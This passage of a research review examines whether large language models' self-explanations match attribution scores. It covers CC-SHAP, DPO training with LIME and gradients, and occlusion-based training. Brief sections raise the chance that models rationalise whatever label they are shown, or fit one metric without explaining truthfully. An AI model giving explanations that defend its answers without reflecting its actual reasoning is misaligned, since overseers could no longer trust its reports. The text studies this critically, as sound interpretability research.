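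Huang and colleagues warn against comparing self-explanations from different prompts. They calculated separate occlusion and LIME scores for each prompt, but this doesn't make the prompts comparable. If a self-explanation matches occlusion better under one prompt than under another, ChatGPT may have identified the words behind its decision more accurately, or the decision may have depended on fewer and more obvious words.

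Asking for an explanation in the same prompt can change the label even if the label comes first in the answer, because the model processes the whole prompt before it produces the label. To keep the label fixed, the request for an explanation has to come after the model has given the label, or in a separate conversation.

| When the model receives the request | Can the request change the label? | What the model can see when it explains |
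|---|---|---|
| In the same prompt, before it answers | Yes | The text, and the label if that comes first |
| In a later turn | No | The text, the original question and its answer |
| In a separate prompt that states the label | No | The text and the label |
| In a separate prompt without the label | No | The text only |

For film reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle asked the model for the important words only after it had given its label, so the wording of that request could not affect the label. Researchers could test the effect of rewording in the same way, by copying the conversation up to the label and changing only the follow-up question. Apart from random variation, any differences between the explanations would then come from how the model reported its decision. Every version of the explanation could be compared with the same set of attribution scores.

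Fayyaz and colleagues used a separate prompt that stated the label, and Madsen and colleagues asked for the important words in a new session without showing the model its earlier answer. Both designs keep the original label fixed, but the model has to read the text again under a different instruction, much as another model would, and can't use the internal representations it computed while choosing that label. These designs test whether a model can identify the words it relied on, but with less information about the original decision.

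Fayyaz and colleagues note that attribution methods avoid the problem of users phrasing their questions differently. This is true of the request for an explanation, which attribution methods don't need, but rewording the prompt that asks for the label can still change their scores.

If a model is asked for the important words in a later turn, it has already chosen a label, so this setup can't test what happens when it names the words first. Researchers could study that order by calculating occlusion scores under both prompts and comparing them. If the scores were nearly the same, the two decisions would probably be similar enough to compare the self-explanations directly.

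A model that sees its earlier answer may also just defend it. Researchers could test for this by replacing that answer with the opposite label before asking which words mattered. If the model readily named words that supported a label it had not chosen, its usual explanations might also be arguments for whatever label appears in the conversation.

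## Can training bring a model's explanations closer to its attribution scores?

Training can bring a model's explanations closer to its attribution scores, but when the explanations are ordinary sentences, the gains have been small and have mostly not held up under a different attribution method. Admoni and colleagues trained Llama models to base their explanations more on the question words that their answers depended on, but the average rank correlation rose by only 0.01 to 0.05. Training models to name one influential word has produced larger gains, but the training and testing used much the same deletion procedure.

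### Attribution scores for an explanation

A model doesn't have to name or score any words for this comparison. Its written explanation is also output, so an attribution method can measure how much each word of the question contributed to it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, did this with SHAP. Their measure, CC-SHAP, works as follows:

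1. Estimate the Shapley value φ of each input token for the model's answer.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation.
3. Turn the values into shares by dividing each by the sum of their absolute values: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|.
4. If the output has several tokens, average each input token's shares over them.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's shares.

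Suppose a question about sailing contains the words "sails", "calm" and "sea". If their shares are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 for the answer, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the explanation, the similarity is 0.29. It is low because "calm" made the answer less likely but contributed the most to the explanation.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks, using only 100 examples per task because each example took about four minutes. On e-SNLI, average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.11 for Llama 2 7B to 0.18 for the chat version of Mistral 7B, where 1 is a perfect match. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training. They found no trend with model size.

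They say they measured self-consistency, not faithfulness. In their view, a faithful explanation must depend on the same input words as the answer, but a false explanation can do so too. For example, a model could write that "sails" had no influence on its answer. That sentence would itself depend on the word "sails", so it could score well even if "sails" had determined the answer.

Some faithful explanations would also probably not score well. An explanation that compares the chosen option with the rejected ones will depend on the words in the rejected options, even if those words hardly affected the answer.

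### A larger comparison with LIME and gradients

Admoni and colleagues applied the same idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, using 21,445 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Scoring one explanation per question with SHAP would have taken about 60 days for each model, at four minutes per explanation. They instead used layer integrated gradients and LIME, with 500 altered copies per output for LIME. Scoring every question once for each model and method would give about 85,800 decisions and, with five explanations per decision, 428,900 explanations. The paper reports totals of over 23,000 decisions and 116,000 explanations.

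On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the average Spearman correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's attribution scores for its answers and for its explanations was 0.18 with LIME and 0.43 with integrated gradients. This difference could come from the scoring methods rather than from a closer connection between answers and explanations. Integrated gradients multiplies each token's average gradient by the token's distance from the baseline. That distance is the same for the answer and the explanation, which could make the two sets of scores more alike. LIME's random sampling adds separate errors to each set, which would make them less alike.

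In one example, Llama 3.2 3B chose "windy", and the words "sails" and "windy" had high attribution scores for that answer. The most consistent of its five explanations was that wind fills sails, with a correlation of 0.25. The least consistent, with a correlation of 0.08, emphasised calm seas.

Among Llama 3.1 8B's five explanations on ECQA, the least consistent with LIME averaged 0.05 and the most consistent averaged 0.32. Chance could produce much of this gap. The Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings of m words has a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1). For a prompt of about 80 words, the best of five random rankings would score about 0.13 above average and the worst about 0.13 below, a gap of about 0.26 compared with the observed 0.27. Shorter prompts would give a wider gap. Scoring the same explanations again with new LIME samples would show how much of the difference is real.

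Consistency was also about the same for right and wrong answers, averaging 0.186 and 0.182 respectively for this model on ECQA, so a high score was not a sign that the answer was correct.

### Training on pairs of explanations

Admoni and colleagues used these scores to train the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two responses. For each training question:

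1. The model answers the question and writes five different explanations of its answer.
2. The attribution method scores the words of the question for the answer and for each explanation. With LIME, this takes six runs of 500 altered copies.
3. The researchers rank the explanations by their Spearman correlation with the answer's scores.
4. They label the highest-ranked explanation "chosen" and the lowest-ranked one "rejected".
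5. Training makes the chosen explanation more probable relative to the rejected one.

In its standard form, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected explanations, and π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls when the chosen explanation gains more probability than the rejected one. The attribution scores only determine which explanation is labelled chosen and which rejected, so they are never given to the model.

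The table shows the average Spearman correlation before and after training. In each row, the researchers used the same attribution method for training and testing. They tested the trained model on explaining both the original model's answers and its own.

| Dataset and method | Model | Before training | Trained model explains the original's answers | Trained model explains its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
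| ECQA, LIME | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| ECQA, LIME | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| ECQA, gradients | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| ECQA, gradients | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |
| ARC-Easy, LIME | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| ARC-Easy, LIME | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |
| ARC-Easy, gradients | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.456 | 0.468 | 0.471 |
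| ARC-Easy, gradients | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.462 |

The correlation rose in every row, but the paper's percentages can make the gains look larger than they are. Admoni and colleagues write that training nearly doubled the worst-explanation score for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a gain of 92.6%. The score went from −0.019 to 0.018, and a percentage gain means little when the starting value is negative.

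For Llama 3.2 3B, most of the improvement appeared only when the trained model also gave the answers. On ECQA with LIME, the trained model's explanations of the original model's answers improved by just 0.001 before rounding, so they would have been almost no more useful for understanding the original model. Training may therefore have changed which words the answers depended on, as well as the explanations.

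When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate only the best explanations from ECQA, without the rejected ones, its average correlation fell from 0.182 to 0.107. The researchers conclude that the model needs the contrast between good and bad explanations to improve.

The training did not seem to make the explanations less convincing. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a scale of 1 to 3, and the averages were 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

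### New questions and new yardsticks

The gains carried over to new datasets. Training Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA raised its average correlation with LIME from 0.195 to 0.216 on CODAH, another set of commonsense questions. But its accuracy on CODAH fell from 81.3% to 77.7%, while accuracy on the training datasets had changed by no more than 1.5%. When the trained model explained the original model's CODAH answers, the correlation was 0.183, lower than before training.

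Results for another family of models were much weaker. For Qwen2.5 7B on ECQA, the correlation for the worst explanation rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087. A change that small is no evidence of an improvement, although Admoni and colleagues say that the trend holds.

The gains also mostly did not carry over from one attribution method to another. After training with gradient scores, none of the average Spearman correlations measured with LIME changed by more than 0.005, and about half fell.

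This may be because LIME and gradients agreed on the best of the five explanations no more often than chance. The paper also reports a top-three agreement of about 0.6 but doesn't define the measure. Random rankings would also score 0.6, whether the measure is the average share of explanations the two methods' top threes had in common or how often one method's top-ranked explanation appeared in the other's top three.

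If the LIME and gradient rankings are unrelated, the explanation rejected using LIME would agree better with the gradient ranking than the chosen one half the time. There would then be no reason to expect training on LIME-based preferences to improve agreement with gradients.

Admoni and colleagues deny that the models learned to exploit quirks of one attribution method. They point out that they trained only on Spearman correlation, yet cosine similarity also rose by up to 92.8%, from about 0.011 to 0.021. But both measures use the same attribution scores, so a quirk in LIME could raise both. Testing with a different attribution method is a better check, and the gains mostly disappeared in that test.

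### Training models to name the influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, studied explanations that name words. They trained Tulu-2 7B and 13B, both versions of Llama 2, on SNLI, sentiment labelling of short social media posts (Sentiment140) and sorting news by topic (AG News).

For each text, they used occlusion, replacing words with a redaction marker instead of deleting them, to find the word that most influenced the model's own label. They then used that word to write a training answer in one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", the word-list answer is "hate", the redaction answer is the sentence with "hate" hidden, and the counterfactual answer is "I love waking up early". They trained a separate model for each combination of style and task on 50,000 of these answers,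 mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training data.

They then tested the models with Madsen and colleagues' consistency check. An explanation passes if the model's label changes when the text is edited as the explanation indicates. The table shows pass rates before and after training, with each explanation limited to one word.

| Style | Task | Tulu-2 7B | Tulu-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
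| Word list | Sentiment140 | 12% → 30% | 14% → 26% |
| Word list | SNLI | 20% → 46% | 18% → 30% |
| Word list | AG News | 25% → 20% | 19% → 28% |
| Redaction | Sentiment140 | 10% → 27% | 11% → 20% |
| Redaction | SNLI | 24% → 36% | 32% → 31% |
| Redaction | AG News | 24% → 32% | 15% → 27% |
| Counterfactual | Sentiment140 | 17% → 24% | 30% → 60% |
| Counterfactual | SNLI | 8% → 17% | 24% → 19% |
| Counterfactual | AG News | 9% → 25% | 5% → 42% |

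The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on correct labels instead of explanations usually had little effect on the pass rate or lowered it, so practice at the task doesn't explain the gains.

The trained model's 30% pass rate on new posts was close to the limit for one-word lists. In a sample of 1,000 training posts, redacting the most influential word changed the 7B model's label 34% of the time. Because Sentiment140 has only two labels, no other one-word list could have passed more often on that sample. The 30% pass rate therefore suggests that the trained model had learned to predict the results of occlusion quite well without running it.

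The word-list models also improved when they could name several words. The 7B model's pass rate on Sentiment140 rose from 22% to 45%. Longer lists don't explain the gain, because Doi and colleagues found improvements at each list length from one to five words. The other two styles did not improve consistently at each length.

Only the word-list style reliably improved on new tasks. Training the 13B model on Sentiment140 raised its word-list pass rate by 7 percentage points on SNLI and 4 points on AG News, roughly half the gain from training on those tasks directly.

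Training on one style of explanation often improved the others. On Sentiment140, the 13B model trained on word lists also wrote better redactions and counterfactuals than the untrained model. The better redactions are less surprising, because the test produces the same edited text whether the model lists "hate" or redacts it. The counterfactual result is stronger evidence of a general ability, since the model has to write a new sentence and the test uses no redaction marker. But a model could also write better counterfactuals just by getting better at spotting emotional words.

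To check whether the models had learned a fixed trick for passing the test, Doi and colleagues listed the words that appeared most often in successful explanations by the model trained on Sentiment140 word lists. These included "not", "no" and "hate" for sentiment, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. The researchers take this difference as a sign that the model had not learned a fixed trick. However, a model that simply picked the most typical word for each topic would also name different words for news and sentiment.

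### More accurate, or fitted to one measure?

A better score makes an explanation more accurate only if the explanation is about what the score measures. If a model's explanation is that its label would change without the word "hate", hiding the word tests this directly, and training the model to pass the test makes such explanations true more often. A higher correlation with LIME doesn't make an explanation such as "wind fills sails" more accurate, because that explanation isn't about LIME scores.

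Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to report whether they had relied on extra information given with a question, such as a user's suggested answer. Each model answered the question and ended with a line naming what it had relied on. To check that line, the researchers removed the information and asked the question four more times. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model repeated it at least three times. They trained the models to credit the information only when it was influential.

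The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential information that a model credited and the share of non-influential information that it left uncredited. A model that always or never credits the information scores 0.50. Training raised four open models' scores from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, the result stayed at chance, so learning the format was not enough to produce the improvement.

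A simple rule that counts the suggestion as influential whenever it matches the answer scored 0.76 to 0.89 on user suggestions, so the overall figures could come partly from spotting a match. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that matched the suggestion, where this rule always gives the same result. The trained models could still identify when the suggestion had made a difference. These results concern whole pieces of information, not single words, and training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at judging other types of information.

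Even an accurate answer about the effect of removing a word can be wrong by another definition of importance. In the invented review, occlusion ranks "funny" first and the Shapley values rank it last. If training doesn't bring a model's explanations closer to a second attribution method's scores, that doesn't prove the model learned a trick, but it does show that users need to know which definition of importance an explanation uses.

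Training could also teach a model facts about texts in general, without improving its access to its own decisions. For example, a model could learn that hiding "not" often changes the label of a short post, as it would for many classifiers. To test this, researchers can train a different model on the same explanations. If the second model does equally well, the explanations don't depend on access to the original model's internal processing.

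In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models, including copies of Llama 3.1 8B, to describe Llama 3.1 8B's internal features and predict the effects of changes, including the removal of part of the input. The copies generally did better than the other models. A judge model gave their descriptions of internal features an average score of 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen3 8B and 74 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, scored 77, so the advantage may come from similar internals and not only from being the same model.

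The copies have another advantage on the feature task, because the researchers insert numbers from inside Llama 3.1 8B directly into the model that explains them. Predicting the effect of removing part of the input requires only text, so it is closer to naming important words. Li and colleagues report that the model also had an advantage over others on that task.

Doi and colleagues did not train a second model to predict Tulu-2's influential words. They judged the trained models only by whether the models' edits changed the label, and did not compare the models' word lists with gradient or SHAP scores. Replacing the named word with a neutral one, instead of the familiar redaction marker, would show whether the models had learned which words mattered or only how that marker affects Tulu-2's output.
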